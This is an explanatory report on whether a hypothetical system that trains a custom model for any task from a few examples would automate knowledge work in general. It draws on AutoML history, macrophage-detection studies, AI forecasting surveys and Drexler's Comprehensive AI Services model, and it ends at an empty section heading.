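# Would an AI system that can train a new model for any task from a few examples automate knowledge work in general?

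## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Machine learning produces programs, called models, by fitting them to examples of a task instead of writing out rules for it. Producing a good model takes skilled work, because someone has to gather the examples, choose a type of model, train it and check the result. For more than a decade, researchers have been automating parts of this work in a field called automated machine learning, or AutoML. Taken to its limit, this effort would produce a system that could train a new model for any task from a few examples supplied by a person. No such system exists yet. Several current debates touch on whether it would automate office and professional work in general or only produce narrow tools faster, though not in those words.

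In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described a dinner where this question came up in a concrete form. A biologist expected AI to advance slowly, and the others asked what she thought it would struggle with. She said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (an immune cell that clears microbes and helps repair tissue) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem for deep learning and said "we could easily train for that."

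Patel took the biologist's side because human workers need no custom training pipeline for each small part of a job. But the researcher's "we" means people, and a pipeline is expensive because it takes their time. Suppose software did all the training after the biologist handed over a few slides, and could do the same for whatever task she brought next. Would it have automated her work?

The researcher was right about the type of problem, since several groups have trained models to find macrophages. How easy it is depends a good deal on the slides. In *A large-scale expert-annotated 3D image dataset of dermal tissue macrophages*, Kardoost, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) worked with mouse skin in which a fluorescent antibody lit up the macrophages. Annotators spent about eight hours each drawing 2,393 boxes around cells, and the group trained a small detector on the boxes. On skin from healthy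 adult mice, the detector found 77% of the macrophages that people had marked, and 78% of its detections were correct. That is a respectable result for a day of labelling, though a biologist who needs an exact count would still have to check the slides.

Without such a marker the job gets much harder. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CytoFormer*, trained a model on 12.1 million cells in tissue with the pink-and-purple stain standard in hospital pathology, labelling each cell by its gene activity. On the F1 score, which penalises both missed cells and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, the model reached 62.4 for macrophages. In one breast section it mistook 44.6% of them for lymphocytes, another kind of immune cell. More data would probably not fix this, since melanocytic (pigment) cells scored 85.0 with only 945 examples in the whole dataset, though the test had just 61 cells. Macrophages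 score badly because they resemble neighbouring cells, and because a macrophage in the lung looks different from one in the liver. Slides also vary between laboratories. *StainCUT*, a paper on making them look alike, attributes this to the stain's concentration, timing, temperature and manufacturer, and to the scanner. Patel gives no details of the biologist's slides, so "easily" may or may not hold for them.

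### Terms

Knowledge work is paid work whose product is information, judgement or decisions. A bookkeeper who decides whether a restaurant bill counts as a business expense does knowledge work, and so does a biologist who examines samples under a microscope.

Narrow automation means a tool that does one kind of task in one domain and that somebody must rebuild for another. A car park's number-plate reader cannot read a doctor's handwriting. In pathology, a domain can be smaller than an outsider would guess. Hermsen, Volk and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative assessment of inflammatory infiltrates in kidney transplant biopsies*, already had a network that found lymphocytes when the stain coloured the cell body. They built another network for lymphocytes with a stained nucleus, and one more for macrophages.

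General delegation means handing over an unfamiliar task, as you would to a capable colleague, without first building a tool for it. For example, an office manager might ask a new assistant to find out why a supplier keeps delivering late and suggest a remedy, even if the assistant has never investigated a supplier before.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. In a spam filter, one weight might raise a message's spam score whenever the word "prize" appears. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs come close to the right answers, which for the spam filter are the labels on thousands of messages that users sorted into junk and not junk. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose. For example, a law firm might train a general language model on its old contracts until the model drafts in the firm's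 style.

Few-shot learning is learning a task from a handful of examples, usually fewer than a hundred. A photo app does this when it can find one friend across an album after its owner has tagged five pictures. In-context learning is picking up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A chatbot does this when someone pastes in three old thank-you notes and asks for a fourth in the same style. A new conversation starts without the notes. The terms overlap because "few-shot" describes how much data the learner gets and "in-context" describes where the learning takes place, so the thank-you notes are an example of both.

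In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of copying right answers. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can learn a video game this way, using the points on the screen as its score. The score can also come from a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an output is correct or good. A few lines of code can verify a finished sudoku, but the closest thing to a verifier for a wedding speech is the guests' judgement.

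### What the model-training system would have to do

In this report, "the model-training system" means the hypothetical software. The steps below describe what it would do in the biologist's case and how the work in each step is divided today.

1. It receives examples, say twenty slides on which the biologist has circled the macrophages. A person supplies these today, and would go on doing so, since the examples are how the system gets its orders.
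2. It settles what the task is. The circles leave open whether she wants a count or an outline of every cell, and whether a missed macrophage is worse than a false one. People mostly do this today, by talking to each other.
3. It obtains more data, by searching public collections, generating artificial examples or asking her to label a few more slides. Software can already do the searching and generating for common tasks. For a laboratory's own slides people still draw the boxes.
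4. It chooses a type of model and trains it. AI agents, meaning language models that can run commands and act on the results, now do this step largely by themselves.
5. It tests the model on examples that it kept out of the training. Software runs the test, but a person has normally supplied the correct answers and chosen the measure of success.
6. It puts the model to use, which means connecting it to the microscope's software and deciding what happens to its output. Agents can do the connecting, and people usually approve the launch.
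7. It notices when the model fails, for instance after the laboratory changes its stain supplier, and goes back to an earlier step. People do most of the noticing, sometimes with a second model as a judge.

The closest existing system covers a surprising amount of this list. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Fastino Labs, describes a large language model agent that starts from a written description of a task. The agent researches the task, downloads datasets, fills gaps with synthetic examples, sets aside a validation set before any training, trains several candidate models and revises its approach after each result. Once a model is in service, the agent sorts the model's recorded failures into types, writes corrective examples and retrains it. It accepts the new version only if no more than two previously correct answers on a fixed test set have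 become wrong.

Still, *Pioneer Agent* is far from handling any task. It trains small models for text, so it can't handle the biologist's slides. Somebody has to write the task description, and a human reviewer or another language model has to judge which answers failed. Deployment also involves people. In *AgentX* (2026), agents improve the recommendations in the Kuaishou video app by proposing changes, writing the code and running trials on live users, but people review the proposals along the way. A reader commenting on a copy of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* imagines a much larger version, in which a population of AI agents works out which skill it lacks, collects the data, builds the practice tasks and trains on them. The commenter grants that it might need a thousand times more data than a human learner.

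### From hyperparameter search to agents that write training code

AutoML began by automating choices about how to train a model. These include hyperparameters, which are settings that a person fixes before training starts, such as how far each step may move the weights. Trying combinations by hand is tedious, and by the mid-2010s programs that search for good ones were in wide use. Some also chose the learning method. *Automating Data Science* (2021) reports that one of these, Auto-sklearn, significantly outperformed human experts in the human track of a 2015/16 AutoML contest, although experts could still improve the best automatic results by adjusting them manually.

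The next target was the design of the neural network itself. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, two researchers at Google, used the fact that a string of choices can describe a network: how many filters each layer has, how large they are, which layers connect. One network, the controller, generated such strings. For each string the system built the "child" network it described, trained it on 45,000 labelled photographs from a standard collection called CIFAR-10, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. That accuracy, after some rescaling, became the controller's reward. The update to the controller was

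$$\Delta\theta \propto (R-b)\,\nabla_{\theta}\log P_{\theta}(d)$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change that one child network causes in the controller's weights $\theta$, $d$ is the child's design, $P_{\theta}(d)$ is the probability that the controller generates that design, $R$ is the child's reward and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. The system averaged these changes over a batch of children. If a child beats the running average, $R-b$ is positive and the choices behind it become more likely; if it falls short, they become less likely. This is reinforcement learning with a verifier that is nothing more than a count of correct labels.

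The search went through 12,800 child networks, with 800 graphics processors (GPUs) training at once. It took two weeks, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field. The best design had an error rate of 3.65%, slightly lower than that of the previous best model of a similar kind.

Google presented the method in May 2017 under the name AutoML. Le and Zoph (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, hoped it would let non-experts create networks for their needs. That November, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection*, applied it to ImageNet, a far larger image collection. Searching directly on ImageNet would have taken many months, so they searched for a good building block on CIFAR-10 and stacked copies of it. The resulting network, NASNet, reached 82.7% accuracy,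 1.2% better than any previously published result. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI created a ‘child’ AI to help it solve problems* described AutoML to general readers as an AI that can build AI.

That description is fair, but the system built networks for a task that people had already defined. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came with labels and an agreed measure of success, and the older AutoML tools all needed both. Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML to Date and Beyond*, describe the usual sequence: a data scientist talks with an expert in the field, turns the goal into a prediction task and compiles the training and test data, and AutoML starts only after that. Few researchers had tried to automate these earlier steps. Of the reviews that *A General Recipe for Automated Machine Learning in Practice* (2023) surveys, only two counted formulating the task as part of AutoML.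 *Automating Data Science* found automation considerably harder where the goal was a matter of taste or trade-offs, as in sorting data into groups that nobody has defined in advance.

Language models reduced the need for a prepared dataset. *Prompt2Model* (2023) took a written instruction, retrieved existing data and a suitable pretrained model, generated more examples and trained a small model for that one task. Later, agents such as *MLE-STAR* (2025) searched directly in code, so they could consider any design they could write, while the older tools could only choose among designs that people had drawn up.

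By 2026 the software built around the language model was becoming optional as well. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested a single coding agent that had one GPU, 24 hours per task, and tools for little more than reading files, writing them and running commands. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions with human leaderboards, it matched or beat four more elaborate systems when all of them used the same strong language model. It reached medal standard about 56% of the time on one set of fourteen tasks. These competitions come with data and a scoring rule, as CIFAR-10 did. So agents have most completely taken over the work that follows once those are settled, which is about where the biologist's conversation with a data scientist would have ended.

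People who have thought about related questions would give three different answers. Some would say yes, because a system that can build a tool for every task can do every task. Patel's argument suggests the answer is no, because a job consists of many small tasks that change from day to day, which a worker learns without a training run. Others would say the system is unnecessary, because a single broadly trained model will handle new tasks from instructions and examples in its prompt.

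## What would count as general automation of knowledge work

People who agree on what the model-training system does may still disagree about whether it has automated knowledge work, because they may be using different standards. At least four are in use. Coverage requires only that some machine can do each task. Delegation requires that an ordinary person can hand over an unfamiliar task and get usable work back. Learning efficiency concerns how little a system needs to pick up a skill, and economic outcome concerns how much paid work machines actually do. The model-training system meets the coverage standard almost by definition, but it could fail the economic one for reasons unrelated to machine learning.

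### Coverage

Coverage means that machines can do every task, possibly with a different tool for each. A number-plate reader, an invoice scanner and a macrophage detector each cover one task, and enough such tools would together cover knowledge work even though none could do another's job.

The standard doesn't specify who builds the tools or how long that takes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in 2023, counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a machine for it within a year, whether or not it would choose to. With the model-training system, a program could do the laboratory's work, perhaps in an afternoon. That would make it much easier to cover many tasks, but the definition already allowed a separate tool for each one.

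AI can already do a good deal of office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person around an hour and a half, language models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the paper projects success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a quality that is just sufficient.

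An average like this doesn't measure coverage, though. A rate of 70% could mean that models always succeed at seven tasks in ten and never at the other three, or that they succeed at every task seven times in ten. Coverage is much closer in the second case, since adding a second attempt and a check may be enough. The group also chose only text tasks that a language model could plausibly do, which leaves out the biologist's slides.

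A system that could train a model for any task from a few examples would cover every task in knowledge work, but it is doubtful that a few examples are enough for every task. A model can learn a lot about macrophages from twenty slides with the macrophages circled, but it can learn very little about whether to open a new branch from five past decisions. If the examples don't convey the task, the system can't determine what the model should learn to do.

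### Delegation

Delegation adds that the person needs no machine-learning skill and that the cost in time and checking is acceptable. A little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose that preparing the examples takes $S$ minutes, doing one item by hand takes $t$ minutes, and checking the machine's work on one item takes $c$ minutes. For $n$ items, the person spends $nt$ minutes working by hand and $S + nc$ minutes using the system, so the system saves time only if

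$$n > \frac{S}{t-c}$$

and only if checking is quicker than doing. Say the biologist spends 200 minutes circling macrophages on her twenty slides. If she needs ten minutes to count the cells on a slide herself and four to check the machine's count, she breaks even after 200/6, or about 33, further slides. If checking takes as long as counting, no number of slides is enough. That can easily happen. The mouse-skin detector that Kardoost and colleagues trained missed nearly a quarter of the marked macrophages, and a biologist who must find the missing ones is more or less counting from scratch.

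Suppose an office manager wants to know why a supplier keeps delivering late. This task comes up once, so $n$ is 1. To supply a few examples, the manager would have to carry out a few investigations, which is more work than doing the one that matters. A new assistant would need only a sentence or two of instruction. For tasks like this, a system that learns from examples is a poor substitute for a colleague, however well it learns.

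The system might reduce $S$ in two ways. It could accept a written description instead of examples, as Pioneer Agent does for its narrow range of text tasks, which would cut $S$ to the time it takes to write a paragraph. Or it could find examples of similar investigations elsewhere. Neither would reduce $c$ much, because judging whether advice about a supplier is sound takes much of the knowledge needed to give it.

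Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) come close to the delegation standard. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The pollsters defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small, so the exact shares mean little, but researchers given the same definition disagreed about whether such a system already existed.

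The model-training system would be hard to classify under that definition, because each model it produces does only the task it was trained for, while the system as a whole handles new tasks by training new models.

### Learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet has given a well-known reason for crediting the producer and not the product, which is that skill is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with allowance for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice, the more intelligent one is the one that gains more skill.

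Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence because a system that hardly generalises at all can perform well at any number of tasks if it has unlimited data or built-in knowledge. On this view, automating every knowledge-work task would not be evidence of intelligence, since a rich enough company could build a separate tool for each one.

In the formal version, the intelligent system does not act on the task directly. It generates a "skill program", which takes in situations and returns responses, and a scoring function grades those responses. Roughly, each task then contributes

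$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

to the system's intelligence. Skill is the level that the skill program reaches. Generalisation difficulty is high when the practice material leaves much of the task unexplained. Priors are what the system already knew that bears on the task, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. The expectation runs over the different courses of practice that could lead to that level of skill, and a weighted average over all the tasks in the scope gives the final measure.

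The model-training system has this form. The macrophage detector is a skill program, and any intelligence belongs to the system that made it. The engineer Eric Drexler similarly distinguishes learning from competence. A skill program is designed for one task, so under this standard the narrowness of each model doesn't count against the system.

Having the right form doesn't guarantee a high score. Zoph and Le's search at Google had that form, but it used 45,000 labelled photographs for a single task. The few examples that a user supplies may also be a small part of what the model-training system learns from. If it downloads a million labelled cells to go with the biologist's twenty slides, the relevant information in them counts as experience. If it starts from a model already trained on most of the world's pathology textbooks, that counts as priors. Either way, the biologist has to label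 only twenty slides, so the system might be excellent for delegation but mediocre by Chollet's measure. The reverse is also possible. A system that learned from three examples but needed a month of computing each time would be useless to the office manager, but it would score well by Chollet's measure, which doesn't include computing time.

Learning efficiency still matters to users indirectly. When a laboratory invents a stain or a firm launches a product, no public data about it exists, so only a system that can learn well from little data can help.

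In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper of nearly the same title, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one manifestation of it. The doubt matters in practice for knowledge work because clients pay for skill, and a tax adviser who learned the trade slowly is worth as much as one who learned it fast.

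### Economic outcome

The economic standard is that machines actually do most paid work. Several well-known definitions of AGI sound similar but describe what machines are able to do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Patel suggests "being able to completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs". Machines could meet both definitions without meeting the economic standard. For example, they could outperform bookkeepers for years while clients and regulators still insisted on a human bookkeeper.

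OpenAI's definition includes physical work and requires a high degree of autonomy, so a system that waits for a person to bring it each task and a set of examples might not qualify. Patel's definition counts whole jobs. If every job consisted of twenty equal tasks and machines could do nineteen of them, machines would cover 95% of tasks but would not have completely automated any job. A job may also involve something that no list of its tasks would include.

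The AI Impacts surveys, which have polled authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016, show how much the wording can matter. In the two questions, as printed by Grace and colleagues, "high-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and "full automation of labor" arrives when "machines could be built" that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents were instructed to consider "feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore departs from the wording respondents saw when it describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment.

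In the forecasts, the two milestones are generations apart, even though an occupation is presumably made of tasks and the milestones should therefore fall close together. The table shows the year by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, according to the pooled answers.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
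| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on AI Impacts' survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the newest figures are two years old. About 10% of the researchers it invited replied. People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to invite.

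Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. One possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such an occupation is likely to name a late year. Smaller changes in the questions also affect the answers. In 2023, respondents asked to give a year for a set probability put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a set year put it 34 years away. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey's lead researcher recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

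The wording of the later milestone is also odd because "machines could be built" allows a separate machine for every occupation, which is almost exactly the coverage standard. If the model-training system worked as described, and if a job were no more than a set of trainable tasks, full automation of labor would arrive at about the same time as the system. Researchers who answer "2098" evidently have in mind something harder than the milestone as worded.

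A newer panel used a definition of AGI that is closer to knowledge work because it leaves out physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, with an inference cost (the cost of running the model) of at most five times that of the equivalent human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert gives a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which is somewhere between those two years.

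That is later than 2042, although the target is easier in most respects because it excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and permits a higher price. The two dates aren't strictly comparable, since different people answered and the institute asked when the panel would agree. Still, it is very unlikely that either group derived its dates from the definitions.

The institute's cost limit is also a poor fit for the model-training system. A small trained model costs almost nothing to run, and the main expense is training it. If the system spent $3,000 on computing to train a model for a one-off job that an assistant would do for $200, the definition would count that as cheap.

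Forecasts of actual use are more modest. Portfolio reports that experts on the same panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Both forecasts are for AI assisting with work, which is a good deal less than doing it.

### Moving the goalposts

People who expect rapid progress often accuse sceptics of changing the definition whenever AI meets it. Patel grants that this is often fair but defends some shifting. Writing just after Google released Gemini 3, he says that in 2020 he would have been certain such a model could automate half of knowledge work. Developers have since solved general understanding, few-shot learning and reasoning, which he had thought would be enough, yet models still cannot do his 95% of jobs. He concludes that there is more to intelligence and labour than he had realised, and cites as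 evidence that AI companies are not earning trillions of dollars.

Patel is right that it can be fair to add requirements to a test. Parents who wonder whether a teenager can live alone might first ask whether he can cook. If he cooks well but never pays a bill, they can fairly add bills to the list, because cooking was only a rough guide to whether he could live alone. Few-shot learning was a similarly rough guide to whether an AI system could automate knowledge work. The model-training system would be a very strong few-shot learner, so Patel's own experience gives him some reason to doubt that it would be the last thing needed.

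A sceptic can always say that something is still missing. Patel expects that by 2030 models will have improved a lot at continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job, and will be earning hundreds of billions. He expects to say even then that "X, Y, and Z" are missing. Unless someone specifies what these are, no result can count against him. Sceptics' recent forecasting record isn't encouraging either. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Patel could accept these findings, since his complaint is that models become impressive faster than they become useful.

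Revenue is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Trillions in revenue could be missing because the models lack some ability or because firms are slow to buy them. Patel dismisses slow adoption by pointing out that companies hire people all the time, and he quotes the writer Steven Byrnes on skilled immigrants, who fit into an economy at once. But firms already know how to employ a newcomer, who has a contract and can be held responsible. They don't have an established way to employ a system that trains a new model for every task, and they would have to decide who signs off on each model. Poor sales would therefore be weaker evidence of limited ability for this system than for a human-like worker on a server.

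Changing the test is reasonable, then, if the target stays the same and the new test is stated before the results come in. Delegation is the best of the four targets for judging general automation. Coverage leaves out the resources needed to automate each task, learning efficiency describes the learner more than the work, and the economic outcome depends heavily on law and habit. One could test delegation by giving the system every new task that comes up in an office over a month, and comparing the hours people spend on examples and checking with the hours they would spend briefing and supervising a capable new colleague.

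| Standard | Provisional verdict on the model-training system | Fact on which the verdict depends |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Yes, for every task that examples can convey | How much a few examples, plus data the system can find or make, tell it about the task |
| Delegation | Yes for work that recurs and is quick to check; doubtful for one-off tasks | Whether preparing examples and checking results takes less time than doing the work |
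| Learning efficiency | Right form, score unknown | How much prior knowledge and extra data the system uses beyond the user's examples |
| Economic outcome | Not by itself | Whether jobs divide into trainable tasks, and whether firms adopt the resulting models |

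## The argument that a system able to build tools for any task is general

Some people would call the model-training system general because it can always produce a new model for the next task, even though each model does only one. In the same way, a locksmith who can cut a key for any door doesn't need a master key. Eric Drexler developed this argument at length in 2019, when translation and image recognition were still the best-known uses of deep learning. More recently, people who follow the AI companies have applied it to the companies themselves, which find out what their models can't do and then train them to do it.

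### Services that develop other services

In the AI safety debates of the late 2010s, many people expected general AI to arrive as a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an alternative. AI developers were mostly providing services, by which he means tasks done for a client, whether the client is a person or another program. He asked how far a growing collection of services could go, and concluded that it could do whatever a general agent could. He calls the result Comprehensive AI Services. The argument has four steps:

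1. People value AI for the work it does for them, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability.
2. Developing a new service is also work, and it breaks down into tasks much like the model-training system's seven steps, from interpreting the client's request to upgrading the service in use.
3. AI can gradually take over human tasks, so it can take over these too. Drexler points to the automated search for network designs at Google as an early case, though he expected people to go on defining the search spaces and the tasks for some time.
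4. A collection of services that includes the development of new services can therefore extend itself to any task that a client brings.

Drexler says that "comprehensive" in his model means the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". He thinks anyone who believes a general agent could offer a service beyond the collection has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible or coherent. This makes the collection general more or less by definition, so the argument depends on whether AI can take over the development tasks.

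This argument is circular as a case for automating knowledge work in general, because anyone who accepts that AI can take over human tasks has already accepted that it can take over bookkeeping and law. It is not circular for the model-training system, which is assumed to do most of the development tasks. If that system can build a service for any task, the services together can do any task.

Drexler's collection still differs from a system that only trains models, because it includes a service that coordinates the others and gives the client one point of contact. Someone launching a product needs a price, a contract, a leaflet and a delivery schedule that all fit together, and four excellent models working independently won't provide that. Coordination is also a task, so the model-training system could train a fifth model to do it, but it would need examples of good coordination, which are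 much harder to supply than twenty slides with the macrophages circled.

Drexler thinks coordinated specialists can be general because companies already are. No one person could run a chemical plant, because it takes chemistry, finance, engineering and customer relations, and few people master more than one of these. Companies can do it because the fields depend little on each other, so different people can learn them at the same time. He adds that division of labour can appear without being planned. In a translation model from 2017, one component passed pieces of each sentence to a few of thousands of small networks, and the networks came to specialise in different aspects of language during training.

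### Learning in one place, working in another

Drexler argues that a collection of finished models can be called intelligent even if none of them will ever learn anything more, because we use the word both for the ability to learn, as with a bright child, and for the ability to do difficult things, as with an expert. The two are hard to separate in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system, releasing a fixed version and continuing the learning elsewhere. He imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. If she still solved difficult problems brilliantly, he argues, we would still call her intelligent.

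She would have trouble keeping her job, though. She could answer a hard legal question, but during a year-long lawsuit she would come in each morning not knowing what the other side had conceded the day before. Drexler would presumably have another service do the remembering, or upgrade the model at intervals. Good notes would certainly help her, but Patel and his critics disagree about whether notes and upgrades can fully replace learning on the job.

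Separating learning from work lets many copies pool their experience, which is a large advantage. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, which send what happens on the road to a central development team instead of each learning alone. If $N$ copies do similar work, together they gather a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time one copy would need, and the training cost per copy is $1/N$ of the total. If the developers fix every new kind of error as soon as it first occurs, the chance that any particular copy makes it is at most $1/N$. A learner that had to ask for help in every new situation would be intolerable as a sole assistant, but the burden on each office is small when thousands share it.

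### Whether new services are cheap and quick to build

The ability to build a service for any task is of little use if each new one takes six months and a lot of money to build. Drexler recognises this problem, and suggests saving time and money by building a new service only when no existing one will do.

He proposes to represent every task and every service as a vector, meaning a list of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together. A common way to measure closeness is the cosine similarity

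$$\cos(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}$$

where $q$ stands for the client's request and $k$ for a service on offer. A value near 1 means a close match, while two unrelated vectors in a space of many dimensions usually score near 0. Searches of this kind were already fast in 2019. One method could find a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

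If an existing service closely matches the request, the system uses it. If the closest service is only roughly right, the system can fine-tune it. If no service is close enough to fine-tune, a metalearning program, one that has learned how to train models for a whole family of tasks, builds a new service. If the request falls outside every such family, a research system tries out new designs, training methods and datasets. Each fallback can handle a wider range of requests than the one before it, but is slower and more expensive.

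How well this works depends on whether the distances predict how well a service performs on a task, as Drexler wants them to. "Find the macrophages in this skin sample" and "find the macrophages in this liver sample" are worded almost identically, but macrophages look different in different organs, so a detector for one may do badly on the other. A program could learn the distances from test results, but a new task comes with only the client's description and examples. A human expert would start with the same information but would know to ask which organ.

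The pooling argument can be added to the arithmetic of delegation. Suppose it costs $F$ to develop a service that $N$ clients share. Each client spends $S$ on explaining their own case, uses the service $n$ times, and pays $c$ each time for running it and checking the result. The cost per use is

$$\frac{F}{Nn}+\frac{S}{n}+c$$

and pooling reduces only the first term. Return to the office manager with the late supplier. Many firms have late suppliers, so a developer could spend $50,000 on a service that investigates them, and if 10,000 offices each used it once, the development would cost $5 an office. But every manager would still have to explain the firm's contracts, its order history and the phone call in which the supplier promised to do better. An assistant who has worked there for a year knows most of that already. So Drexler's argument is strong for skills that many clients share,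 and much weaker for knowledge that only one office has.

Recent experience with custom training is mixed. *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)*, an essay in the newsletter Splitting Infinity, presents a modern version of the services model, in which AI companies solve any given problem by building a benchmark for it and applying reinforcement learning to a language model. The essay describes the benchmarks as "painstakingly" built, so people still do the laborious part. Yichuan Wang (2026), in *Rethinking RL as a Service and the Position of RL Infrastructure*, doubts that this is a good business at present. A firm that wants better results in its own field usually gets more for its money by writing better prompts, letting a leading model look things up in the firm's documents, and building specialised software around the model.

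Wang's judgement counts against the assumption that new services are cheap, but it concerns 2026 prices, and the model-training system would remove much of the labour that makes custom training expensive. The judgement might also mean that a broadly trained model already does most of what a custom one would. If so, cheaper training wouldn't attract many customers.

### Objections from 2019, and what language models changed

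Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after several conversations with Drexler, who also commented on drafts of his summary. Ngo broadly accepts that AI services will surpass people in many fields before any single system does so in all of them. But he thinks Drexler underestimates how strongly the services will merge into something like one agent with goals of its own. He also thinks Drexler's model may fit the early stage of AI development better than the later one, when AI becomes really dangerous.

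Drexler had reasons to expect the services to stay separate. In 2019 it was hard to train one system even on a range of similar games, and he could not see why anyone would train a single network, end to end, to drive cars, make conversation and do AI research. He also accepted that a collection of services could be used to build a dangerous agent. Whether he or Ngo was right makes little difference to the automation of knowledge work, since services that merged into one agent would be at least as general as before. Ngo's point does matter a great deal for deciding whether such a system is safe to build.

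The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, was likewise mostly concerned with safety. He thought services might be easier to control than a single agent, but worried that people would misuse them and that it would be hard to make them serve the common good. Drexler's report has a chapter on such risks, including services that help criminals or are designed to be addictive. Drexler offers ways to reduce these risks but doesn't claim to remove them.

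The more serious problem for Drexler's picture came a month after his report, when OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, says the report neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The essay's author had the impression from the report that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy, but allows that Drexler may not have meant this. A commenter on the essay at LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, goes further and says that AI has been moving towards one huge unified system instead of the millions that Drexler expected.

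Drexler's report does suggest fine-tuning the nearest existing network rather than starting every service from scratch. His favourite example is translation, where broad knowledge of the world makes a narrow service better. Still, he didn't foresee how much a single model would be able to do.

Drexler said as much when he looked back on the report after the release of GPT-4. He thought his abstract account of how AI is developed and organised still fitted the facts well, although the technology had turned out very differently from what he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but now one model could translate, summarise, hold a conversation and write code. He conceded that this significantly weakened, but did not destroy, his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also noted that developers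 still adapt general models to particular roles through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts, and that a model with broad abilities is easier to specialise.

That last observation helps his case. Building a service for every task looked far too expensive when developers had to train each one from scratch. Adapting a model that can already process English and recognize an invoice takes far less data and money. Language models have therefore made cheap new services more plausible, but they have also weakened the idea that a separate model for each task is the natural way to provide them.

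### The pipeline argument

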